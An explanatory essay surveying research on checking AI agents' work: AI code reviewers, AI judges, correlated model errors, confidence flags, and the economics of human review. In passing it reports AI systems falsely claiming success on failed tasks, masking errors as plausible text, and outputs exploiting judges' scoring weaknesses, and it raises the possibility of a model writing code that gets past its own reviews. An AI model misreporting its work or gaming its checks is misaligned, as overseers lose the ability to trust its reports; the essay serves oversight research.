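When a person has to read an agent's work, most of the cost is the reader's time. An AI review often costs less than a dollar, so it would help a great deal if one AI system could check another. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike based this hope on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He argued, much as Christiano did about security flaws, that if another model identifies the faulty line and gives an input that makes it fail, a person only has to confirm the bug, not find it.

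Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that checking work is easier than doing it in many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Writing a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet when two committees judged the same papers as a test, they agreed on about three quarters of their decisions. That figure overstates the reviewers' reliability a little, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

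Leike also lists exceptions. If you suspect a program contains something harmful, you can't safely run it to check, and rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw. The person also has to know when to trust the critic, because a critic that reports nothing gives them nothing to confirm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that faults in AI-written research may be harder for people to spot than faults in human research, partly because training on human approval rewards work that looks correct.

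### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has an AI model review every pull request in its own projects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that the reviewer should comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

P is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost that fixing the fault would save, V is the cost of having a person check the comment, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. The comment's expected net benefit is positive when P is greater than (V + F)/(S + F).

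Suppose a bug would take two hours to deal with if it got through, and checking a reviewer's comment takes ten minutes. Suppose also that a false alarm does as much harm as losing another ten minutes, because the developer takes the next comment less seriously. The reviewer should then comment if it is more than 20/130, or about 15%, sure that it has found a bug. A comment on a spelling mistake that saves five minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes ten.

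V can be much larger than ten minutes. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) describes thinking that a comment on her code was wrong, until an hour's investigation showed that the comment was right. With V at 60 minutes, the threshold in the example rises to 54%.

The rule reduces false alarms by leaving out the reviewer's low-confidence findings. If the reviewer gives a serious bug a 10% probability and the threshold is 15%, it doesn't report the bug to the developer. Trębacz and colleagues accept a somewhat lower detection rate because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. A team working on something dangerous can instruct the reviewer to report more.

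The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes entirely by itself. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. These rates show how often authors found a comment worth acting on, which isn't quite the same as how often the comments were right. Trębacz says that even experienced engineers find it very hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. The figures also don't show how many faults remain in the 64% of Codex pull requests that received no comment.

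To find out how much computing a review needs, Trębacz and colleagues tested an AI reviewer on human-confirmed faults in OpenAI's code, varying its computing budget. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms. With smaller budgets, the detection rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test set contained only faults that people had already found, so it can't show how well the reviewer detects the ones that people miss.

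The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, which could learn to write code that gets past its own reviews. Trębacz and colleagues cannot measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds useful faults in AI-written and human-written code. So far they see no sign that it is getting worse.

They also worry that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee. Some projects may already depend on AI reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. About 13,000 had a recorded review, and only agents had reviewed 59% of those. Maintainers may have read some of these pull requests without leaving a comment.

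### Reviewers that break working code

OpenAI's reviewer works better when it can see the whole project and run the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested reviewers that could do neither. They gave 116 programming puzzles to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had each review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer read the puzzle and the draft and returned a final program, which the researchers ran on hidden tests. The table gives the share of programs that passed.

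| Writer | No review | GPT-5.5 reviews | Claude reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's draft programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 3. Reviews helped only where the drafts had many faults. Even then, a GPT-5.5 draft reviewed by Claude cost 44 cents per puzzle, while Claude writing alone cost 23 cents and did slightly better.

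The damage happened because the reviewer could replace the draft without a test. If the reviewer had needed to supply a test case for each suspected bug, as at Mozilla, a computer could have run the tests and kept the original draft whenever it passed.

### Picking the best of several drafts

An AI judge can also save a person's time by choosing among drafts. The agent writes, say, 16 versions, the judge scores them, and the person reviews only the highest-scoring one. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) calculates how much this helps when the judge is imperfect.

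Suppose each draft's true quality G and the judge's score P are measured in standard deviations from their averages. If G and P are jointly normal with correlation r, then G = rP + e, where e is random, averages zero and is independent of P. The judge picks the draft with the highest P, so that draft's expected quality is r times its score. Picking the best of N drafts therefore gains, on average, r times what a perfect judge would gain.

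The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge choosing among 16 drafts gains that much, and a judge whose scores correlate with true quality at r = 0.5 gains 0.88. If the drafts average 70 marks with a standard deviation of 10, the perfect judge picks one worth about 88 on average and the imperfect judge one worth about 79. The imperfect judge would need nearly 3,000 drafts to match the perfect judge with 16, so generating more drafts is an inefficient way to make up the difference.

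Even so, an imperfect judge could be very useful in office work. In OpenAI's GDPval study, about 39% of GPT-5's results were good enough. If quality varies between drafts as the formula assumes, a judge with r = 0.5 would raise that to about 75% by choosing the best of 16. If a worker tries the AI's result once before doing the task by hand, the average time would fall from 360 minutes to about 216, for roughly $12 of computing, ignoring the judge's time and cost. The real gain would be smaller, because on a hard task all 16 drafts may share the same fault.

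The formula also depends on the normal distribution. In Reddy and Karmakar's tests, one real AI judge had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the true results, but its choices were worth 74% as much as a perfect judge's because it tended to rank good programs near the top. The choices of an artificial judge with a correlation of 0.5 were worth only 32% as much as a perfect judge's.

### Optimising against the judge

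The more drafts the judge has to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them exploits a weakness in its scoring. Reddy and Karmakar showed this with a judge that scored tiny programs by their surface features without running them. As the number of candidates rose to 2,048, the judge's score for its chosen program kept rising, but the program's true quality, the share of test cases it got right, peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10. With a judge that ran the programs, quality reached 0.83. In a larger version of the experiment, quality levelled off instead of falling, and with a stronger judge it kept improving.

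The effect was milder with real AI models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 32 programs for each problem and then judged them without running them. Its choices were worth 84% as much as a perfect judge's when it had two programs to choose from, and 73% when it had 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. None of the programs had been written to deceive, but among 32 attempts there was often one that looked much better than it was.

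Training a model against an AI judge puts far more pressure on the judge than choosing among 32 drafts does. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed judge, the judge's scores rose while the model's true performance fell by 90%. In another run, they kept updating the judge with the results of running about 10% of the programs, and true performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed judge. The experiments were small, and Reddy and Karmakar report that several of their predictions failed. But the results suggest that a company using an AI judge should keep checking a sample of the judge's approved work by another method, especially work with unusually high scores.

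### Models that make the same mistakes

Having a second AI model check the first one's work helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

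Suppose a checker answers each question itself and accepts the first model's answer if the two match. Of 100 questions the first model gets wrong, the checker also gets 50 wrong. On about 30 of those, it gives the same wrong answer as the first model and so accepts it. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept about 17. The checker therefore catches 70% of the errors instead of 83%.

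In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that pairs of models shared more wrong answers than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, pairs whose writing had the most patterns in common scored 0.17, and pairs with the fewest in common scored 0.09. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared mistakes, but it doesn't eliminate them.

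A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often missed the right answer even though at least one model had it on 98.4% of questions.

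Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and two other companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people. At 0.77, averaging the forecasts of three equally skilled models reduces the squared error by only about 15%, compared with two thirds if their errors were independent. These are older models, but if newer ones are similar, the furniture company gains little by asking three of them about Poland.

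Using several models works best when a problem has many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model attempt each of 30 competition mathematics problems 12 times, then compared ways of choosing an answer. When the model scored its own attempts, its choice was right 30% of the time. Its most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. When models from several companies solved each problem separately, the answer most of them reached was right 56.7% of the time, as good as a perfect judge could do by choosing from the single model's 12 attempts.

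If the models on such a panel disagree, the workflow can also stop and refer the problem to a person. But the panel gives no warning if all the models make the same mistake. In Liu's tests this never happened on the hardest competition problems, but on general-knowledge questions with ten options, the whole panel chose the same wrong answer 14% of the time. The panel also uses more computing than the original work, because each member solves the problem from scratch.

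Finding faults in a document differs from choosing an answer because a second reviewer can catch faults the first missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found more, but still only 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 didn't do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also excluded some of the data because its origin was uncertain.

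### Grading work that has no answer key

For presentations, legal arguments and research proposals, the usual test of an AI grader is how often it agrees with experts. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that their AI grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%. The assumptions that imply each expert is right about 82% of the time also imply that the grader is right about 75% of the time. But if the same things, such as a polished layout, mislead both the grader and the experts, they could agree often and still be wrong.

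Other comparisons also put AI graders close to people:

- In *LexRubric* (2026), which breaks legal tasks down into detailed scoring points, an AI grader agreed with experts on 79% of the points.
- In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more than the 58% at which the experts agreed with each other. There were only ten pairs of reports.

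An AI grader may do worse on AI-written work, which is what companies most want it to check. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for an expert in grading answers to German law problems. It passed on human-written answers but failed on AI-written ones. Its scores for whether the result was correct correlated with the expert's at 0.76 on human answers and 0.62 on AI answers. A company that validates its grader on old human work could therefore overestimate how well the grader will check an agent's work.

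Agreement between AI graders is even weaker evidence that their grades are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three people on the same answers. The judges agreed with people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other on overall task quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the parts of a scoring guide that AI judges disagreed about most. On one set of summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Someone who saw only the judges' scores might have thought the grading had improved.

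A better test is to plant faults, as Leike suggested in his talk. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. They then showed models each pair in both orders and asked which design was sounder. Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers had already removed pairs that several models found easy, so this score understates how well the models would do on typical flaws. However, human reviewers judged only about 86% of the pairs to be valid.

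The models' explanations show that they tended to prefer a flawed design if it was more specific or closer to common practice. One model preferred a design that leaked information to the system under test, because it at least disclosed the leak. Another called the same design choice a red flag when it read the original first and a perfect solution when it read the original second.

Asking for each comparison in both orders exposes many of these errors, because the model's answer changes with the order. Opus 5 was right in about 87% of single comparisons, so it must have changed its answer in about 18% of pairs and chosen the flawed design both times in about 4%. If the workflow sends the 18% to a person, about 95% of the remaining answers are right. The check helps less with the older Opus 4.6, which changed its answer in about 46% of pairs and was right in about 80% of the rest.

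### Checking a few steps of a long run

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, such as opening a file, editing it and running tests. Checking only the finished fix can't stop the agent from wasting time on a bad approach, but checking each step takes a lot of work. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide which steps need a closer look. The small model scores each step the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent suggests alternatives, and the small model picks one before the agent continues.

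They tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with an agent based on the model MiniMax-M2.7. The agent took about 46 steps per task, and the small model asked for alternatives at 3.43% of them, or between one and two per task. The share of tasks solved rose from 75.47% to 77.20%, about nine more tasks, and the total cost rose by 9%. Results varied by about one percentage point between runs, so the gain is somewhat uncertain. But a different agent, which the small model hadn't seen in training, improved by a similar amount.

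Checking every step did no better. When MiniMax-M2.7 itself compared alternatives at every step, the agent solved 75.27% of tasks at 3.35 times the original cost. Zou and colleagues suggest that alternatives from the same model are often so similar that the checker struggles to tell them apart. Each extra comparison then risks replacing a good step with a worse one. In an early experiment, checking only the last steps before the agent finished, about 4% of the total, worked slightly better than checking all of them.

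Checking only at the end also did little for MiniMax-M2.7. The agent made three complete attempts at each task, and the same model chose which one to submit. It solved 75.85% of tasks at 3.5 times the original cost. A perfect judge choosing from the same attempts would have solved 82.20%, so the model captured only about 6% of the possible gain. The other agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, captured about 21%.

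Adding the small model raised the cost by 9%, which over 500 tasks equals the cost of 45 ordinary runs. That is about five runs for each additional task solved, compared with about 1.3 runs per solved task for the agent working alone. This is a poor return if the company can leave the remaining tasks undone, but a good one if a programmer would otherwise have to do them. These figures count the small model as free because it ran on the researchers' own machines.

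## Which errors an agent can be made to report, and where that permits deployment

Suppose a company has an agent prepare its payroll every month. Four kinds of thing can go wrong:

1. A step fails outright, such as a request to the database that holds the working hours.
2. The result breaks a stated rule, such as "nobody's pay is negative".
3. The result looks normal but is wrong, because the agent used last year's overtime rate.
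4. Something is missing, such as the payslip of an employee who joined last week.

An agent, or the software around it, can report an error only if something can detect it. A failed request usually produces an error message, and one line of code can check for negative pay. A person or program has to know the new overtime rate to notice that the old one was used. The missing payslip is even harder to notice because there is no document to check.

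### Stopping the work when a step fails or a result breaks a rule

Even an explicit error message can go unreported if only the agent sees it. In Kraishan's experiments, agents that received one still carried on as normal in about one trial in eleven, so it is safer to have the surrounding software stop the work.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 small automated tests and 827 other checks. Its developers documented 22 incidents in eight weeks. The tests and checks passed during most incidents, and people discovered about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output. In the most dangerous cases, the language model received an error and turned it into plausible text for the user. This is only one system, but software that stops a job before the error reaches the model would prevent that kind of failure in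 any system.

Rules can catch wrong results as well as malformed output if someone devises a test that a wrong result is likely to fail. When the commercial search service in *SilentProbe* ignored a limit on company size, it returned exactly as many names as a search without the limit. Software could run the search with and without the limit and stop if the totals matched.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests a guard that looks for evidence of this sort in every tool result. At a fault rate of 25%, agents without the guard got 24.6% of their answers wrong. With it, they answered 67% of the tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. If the unguarded agents answered everything, the guard reduced wrong answers from about 25 per 100 tasks to about two, but it also reduced correct answers from 75 to 65 and left 33 tasks for someone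 else to do. An AI judge without such evidence helped little on faulty results, where about 70% of answers were still wrong whether the judge could block the result or only advise the agent.

Rules of this kind are possible in almost any work. Lean rejects a proof with a gap, a link checker finds a citation with a dead link, and arithmetic shows that a business plan can't break even. But a payslip calculated with last year's overtime rate looks normal. Only a verifier that knows the current rate, such as a program with access to the contracts or the employee who reads the payslip, will find the mistake.

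Omissions are detectable when there is an independent list of what the result should contain. The company has a staff register, so software can check the payslips against it, treat a missing name as a broken rule, and stop. But nobody has a complete list of the studies relevant to a question, the flaws in a browser, or the options open to a furniture maker. A narrow request may also make omissions more likely. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a specific task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. For example, a model asked about a broken rib might not mention a shadow on the lung.

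The table compares the six kinds of work.

| Work | What checks it | Who can check it | How soon | Errors that stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof in Lean | The kernel checks the steps, and a person reads the statement | Anyone can run the kernel; judging the statement takes a specialist | Minutes to a day for the steps, up to weeks for a difficult statement | A statement that doesn't mean what the author intended |
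| Software change | Tests and a reviewer | Anyone can run the tests; the review takes someone who knows the project | Minutes for tests, longer for review, months for some bugs | Faults in cases that no test covers |
| Security report | An input that triggers the flaw | Anyone can run it; maintainers judge the harm | Seconds to run, days to judge | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Office document | A reader | Someone experienced in the occupation | One or two hours | Plausible wrong figures and missing points |
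| Research report | The cited sources | Any careful reader for citations, a specialist for conclusions | Minutes per simple claim, days for the whole report | Missing studies and conclusions that don't follow |
| Strategic advice | Arithmetic and consistency now, results later | Anyone for the arithmetic; perhaps nobody for the recommendation | Years, or never | A bad recommendation that sounds sensible, and options left out |

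In most rows, the person who can run the quick check may not be able to do the rest of the checking. A small company can run a test suite or click on links without hiring anyone, but it may have no specialist to judge a synthesis.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

Where there is no verifier, a company can ask the agent to flag results it doubts. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time, and it flags 60% of its errors but also 10% of its correct work. Of 1,000 results, 100 are wrong, and the agent flags 60 of them along with 90 correct ones. People review those 150 results, which are 15% of the output. The other 850 contain 40 errors, an error rate of 4.7% instead of 10%.

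To get that rate down to 1%, the flag would have to catch about 92 of the 100 errors. Marking more of the correct results doesn't help. If the flag still caught 60% of the errors but marked 20% of the correct results, people would review 24% of the output, and 5.3% of the rest would be wrong.

Even the weaker flag can be worth using when errors are moderately expensive. Suppose that reviews take as long as in GDPval, reviewers catch 95% of errors, and running the agent costs almost nothing. Reviewing only the flagged work is then cheapest if an error costs between about 1.7 and 7 times as much as doing the task by hand. Below that range, reviewing nothing is cheaper, and just above it, reviewing everything is cheaper.

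The quality of such flags varied widely in measurements from 2026. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent based on the same model read each fix and estimated the chance that it was right. The last column gives the chance that a successful fix received a higher estimate than a failed one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

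| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Successful fix ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Some of those failures may have been correct fixes, since OpenAI later judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken. But even if the tests had wrongly rejected a good fix on 30 of the 100 tasks, each model's average estimate would still have been too high.

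The reviewing agents gave 72% of the failed fixes a 70% or better chance of success, so flagging everything below 70% would have caught only 28% of the failures. Telling the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate raised the share the flag would have caught to 55%, and the cost per fix from 23 cents to 52. In one case, an agent that simply reviewed a one-line fix gave it an 85% chance. The agent told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would still drop the new information, and gave it 25%. The fix failed. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes about equally, so it didn't help distinguish them.

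Seeing finished work can also make an agent overconfident. On another task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before any work began, because the solution depended on a technical detail that would be hard to find without an outside reference. After reading a plausible fix, the reviewing agent estimated an 82% chance, but the fix failed.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found a much more useful signal in an agent's confidence at the end of a run. They had five models answer difficult questions by searching the web, and asked for a confidence score at every step. When runs were ranked by their final score, a correct run had about an 85% chance of ranking above a failed one. Halfway through, the chance was at most 60%, partly because early confidence often referred to an approach that the agent later dropped. On BrowseComp, agents changed direction 8.5 times per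 run on average.

About 62% of the runs failed. Flagging runs with a final confidence below 90% would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flags would have been right, but about 17% of the correct answers would also have been flagged. A threshold of 80% would have caught 46% of the failures and flagged about 4% of the correct answers. If these rates held for an agent that is right 90% of the time, the 90% threshold would send 23% of its work to reviewers and leave an error rate of 3.1% in the rest. The 80% threshold would send 8% to reviewers and leave an error rate of 5.9%. The rates may well not hold, because a more accurate agent's remaining errors may be harder to recognise.

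The difference between the two studies may come from what the agents could check. An agent searching the web can often see whether a candidate answer meets the conditions in the question, while the agents that reviewed code could read a fix but not run it. When Li and colleagues tested three models on command-line tasks, where agents see what their commands do, final confidence was again informative, with ranking scores of 79% to 87%. An agent's doubt therefore seems most reliable when the agent can check its own work, which makes it a poor substitute for a verifier on work the agent can't check, where a verifier is most needed.

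*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeds their success rate, so it is useful for ranking results but not as a probability. A company can correct the estimates by comparing past ones with outcomes, if it learns the outcomes. Training a model to make better estimates also requires known outcomes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded small models for estimates that matched the outcomes of their tasks. The models learned to tell earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Strategic advice provides hardly any outcomes for either method to use.

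An agent that flags its likely errors more accurately saves review time, even if its answers are no more accurate. *READY or Not* (2026) measures how many clinical cases people have to review to reach a given reliability. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach 76% reliability. *READY or Not* assumes that people get 90% of the reviewed cases right, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%.

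Agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) includes a test in simulated personal apps, whose databases showed what the agents had actually done. Among agents that explicitly report when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false report of success. AI judges often accepted these reports, partly because they treated a long series of actions as a sign of success. Checking the database directly may be a better approach. For example, software can look up whether a refund exists before an agent tells a customer that it is on its way.

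### Why people skip checks

People don't always look for errors they could find. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much work to hand to an AI system and how hard to check the results. The worker gains from a correct result, loses from a wrong one, and dislikes effort. The basic model assumes the worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

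In one of their examples, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. For a worker who can't spot the AI's mistakes, handing over a task lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and so lowers the average payoff by 1.4 units before counting effort. If doing the task takes 1.3 units of effort, the worker does everything by hand. If it takes 1.5, the worker hands over everything unchecked, and the share of correct results drops from 75% to 65%. Handing over only some tasks is never best, because each one brings the same gain or loss.

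In this example, the employer has 26 units at stake and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. When the worker hands everything over to the AI, the employer loses 2.6 units per task and saves about 0.45. The choice therefore makes sense for the worker but hurts the employer, even though neither has misjudged the AI.

Checking helps only when it finds mistakes, so its benefit shrinks as the AI improves. The example's formulas can be applied to a worker who is good at checking and needs 2.5 units of effort to do a task by hand. This worker checks hard enough to catch about 58% of the AI's mistakes when the AI is right 65% of the time, 44% when it is right 80% of the time, and 21% when it is right 90% of the time, and stops checking at about 94%. The share of wrong final results still falls, from about 20% to 6%, because the AI improves faster than the checking declines.

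This decline in checking is gradual, but workers give up manual work suddenly. A small improvement in checking skill can make a worker switch from manual work to checked delegation while still missing too many mistakes, which leaves the employer worse off. The sudden jumps depend on every delegated task having the same value to the worker. In an extension of the model where the burden rises as the worker delegates more, the change is gradual.

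Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also fit the model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician took a third less time and got 39.5% right. According to the model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is one case, so the example is only an illustration.

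In the model, paying workers for visible checking makes checked delegation more common, but what an employer can see may not be checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users describe adjusting their checks to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One became "more mindless" when rushing. Some skipped checks on purpose, while others didn't notice at the time that their attention had lapsed. People could also keep prompting an agent without thinking about what it produced.

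Even a conscientious reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people watching for a signal miss it more often when it is rarer and when they have been watching for longer. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and catches 95% of the errors, so five get through. A better agent makes only ten errors, but the reviewer has grown used to finding nothing and catches 70%, so three get through. The agent makes 90% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 40%.

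Flags can help with this problem. In the first example, 40% of the flagged results were wrong, so a reviewer would regularly find errors. A company can also plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, though this doesn't guarantee good reviews. The specialists in the *DeepFact* study knew that some claims were hidden tests and still caught at most 76% of the faulty ones.

Companies nevertheless rely mostly on people to evaluate agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of 86 agents already in use, some in pilot projects. It found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey is a year old, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. But *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also reports that people who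 build products on language models want automated evaluation but still depend heavily on human judgment.

### Will more work go unchecked?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu predict that companies will use more and more work that nobody has properly checked. They sort tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
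| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Those that are too expensive to check end up in the runaway risk zone, where a company gains from using the work while other people may bear much of the harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu set the cost of checking equal to the checker's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the checker's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment. Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect experience to become scarcer, because AI does the routine work that junior staff used to learn from.

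The prediction partly assumes that human checking can't get much cheaper, but evidence from security reports contradicts that for some tasks. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and needs two hours to follow an argument about a possible flaw, so the check costs $200. If the sender includes a test that a computer can run, and the expert can read the result in three minutes, the check costs $5. For a company willing to pay up to $50, this moves the task from the runaway risk zone to the safe industrial zone. Formal proofs save even more time, because a mathematician can read a statement instead of a thousand pages of argument.

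Catalini, Hui and Wu expect better monitoring tools to shorten the wait for an outcome, and they count a check that a program can run as automated work rather than human checking. Human checking then stays expensive partly because checks that become cheap through automation are no longer counted as human. For a company deciding whether to use an agent, the total cost of checking matters more than whether the checking counts as human or automated.

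The assumption is more convincing for strategic advice, because no test can show in an afternoon how a company will do in Poland over three years, and it is also convincing for omissions. The prediction doesn't require checking to stay slow, as long as agents' output grows faster than the time per check falls. If agents produce 20 times as many results and each takes a fifth as long to check, the total checking time still quadruples. In the popular open-source projects, agents alone had reviewed 59% of the agent-written changes that had a recorded review. This fits the pattern, but those projects are only one part of the economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu don't measure how much work falls into each zone.

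### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A company could avoid the runaway risk zone by never delegating work that it can't check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a rule called "contract-first decomposition", under which whoever delegates a task must first know precisely how to verify the outcome. If verification would be too subjective, expensive or complicated, they keep splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

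Dividing a job into parts that can be checked separately works well in some cases. A market report on Poland, for example, can be divided into a list of prices, a table of import rules and a calculation of transport costs, and someone can check each against a source. Separate checks also help show which part contains an error, so only that part needs redoing.

Checking each part of a task separately can miss conflicts between the parts. Suppose an agent splits planning a wedding into booking a hall, a caterer and a band. Each booking is genuine and within budget, but the hall is free only on Saturday and the caterer comes on Sunday. Somebody has to check that the parts fit together, and the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of parts. A task with 20 parts has 190 pairs that could conflict.

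Small error rates also add up. If each of 20 parts has a 99% chance of being right after checking, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 82%. The list of parts may itself be incomplete. If a wedding plan leaves out inviting the guests, the wedding can fail even though every part on the list passed its check.

The same problem occurs in software. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of AI agents on security-related programming tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which code could pass its tests and still be insecure. When several agents worked in sequence and one left out a security measure, that measure could stay missing through the later stages.

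Splitting a task into separately checked parts is safest when there is also a check on the whole. Lean checks every step of a proof and that the steps together establish the stated theorem. Bun's developers could let agents translate the program in pieces because the old test suite ran on the finished program. A market report has no such test. Its prices, import rules and transport costs can all be correct while its conclusion that the company should enter Poland is wrong, so a person has to judge the conclusion without much help from the earlier checks.

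### Four ways to use an agent's work

A company can accept an agent's results automatically when a program checks everything the company needs from them. File conversion is a good candidate, because software can convert each file back and compare it with the original. Few checks are that complete, so the company has to weigh the cost of the errors that get through against the cost of human review. In GDPval, reviewing a task cost $86. If one in every 1,000 results is wrong and still passes the automatic check, paying even a perfect reviewer to check every result is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $86,000 on average. Automatic acceptance can make sense without any check where errors cost almost nothing, as with restaurant suggestions.

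Reviewing everything suits work in which errors are expensive and a reviewer can spot them in much less time than it would take to do the work. The company also needs enough reviewers. An agent that produces 40 documents a day, each taking 109 minutes to review, needs about nine full-time reviewers. If the company has only three, it should limit the agent to 13 documents a day, because otherwise the reviews will get shorter and miss more errors.

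A company can rely on reviewing a random sample when it can limit and undo the damage from an error. Suppose people read 10% of the results and catch 80% of the errors in them. Each error then has an 8% chance of being caught, so the agent makes 12.5 errors on average by the time someone catches one. This average doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, though an agent that errs more often reaches it sooner. One time in 20, at least 36 errors pass before the first is caught. This is a minor problem if each error is a $50 overpayment that the company can reclaim, but if each costs $20,000, the average loss by the time someone catches one is $250,000.

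Sampling is a poor safeguard for irreversible actions. Tomašev and colleagues give the examples of executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider. They recommend stopping the work immediately or sending it to a person when an irreversible, critical task fails, while software can reassign a reversible one. A company can also have the agent draft 100 emails, then read a sample before the software sends any.

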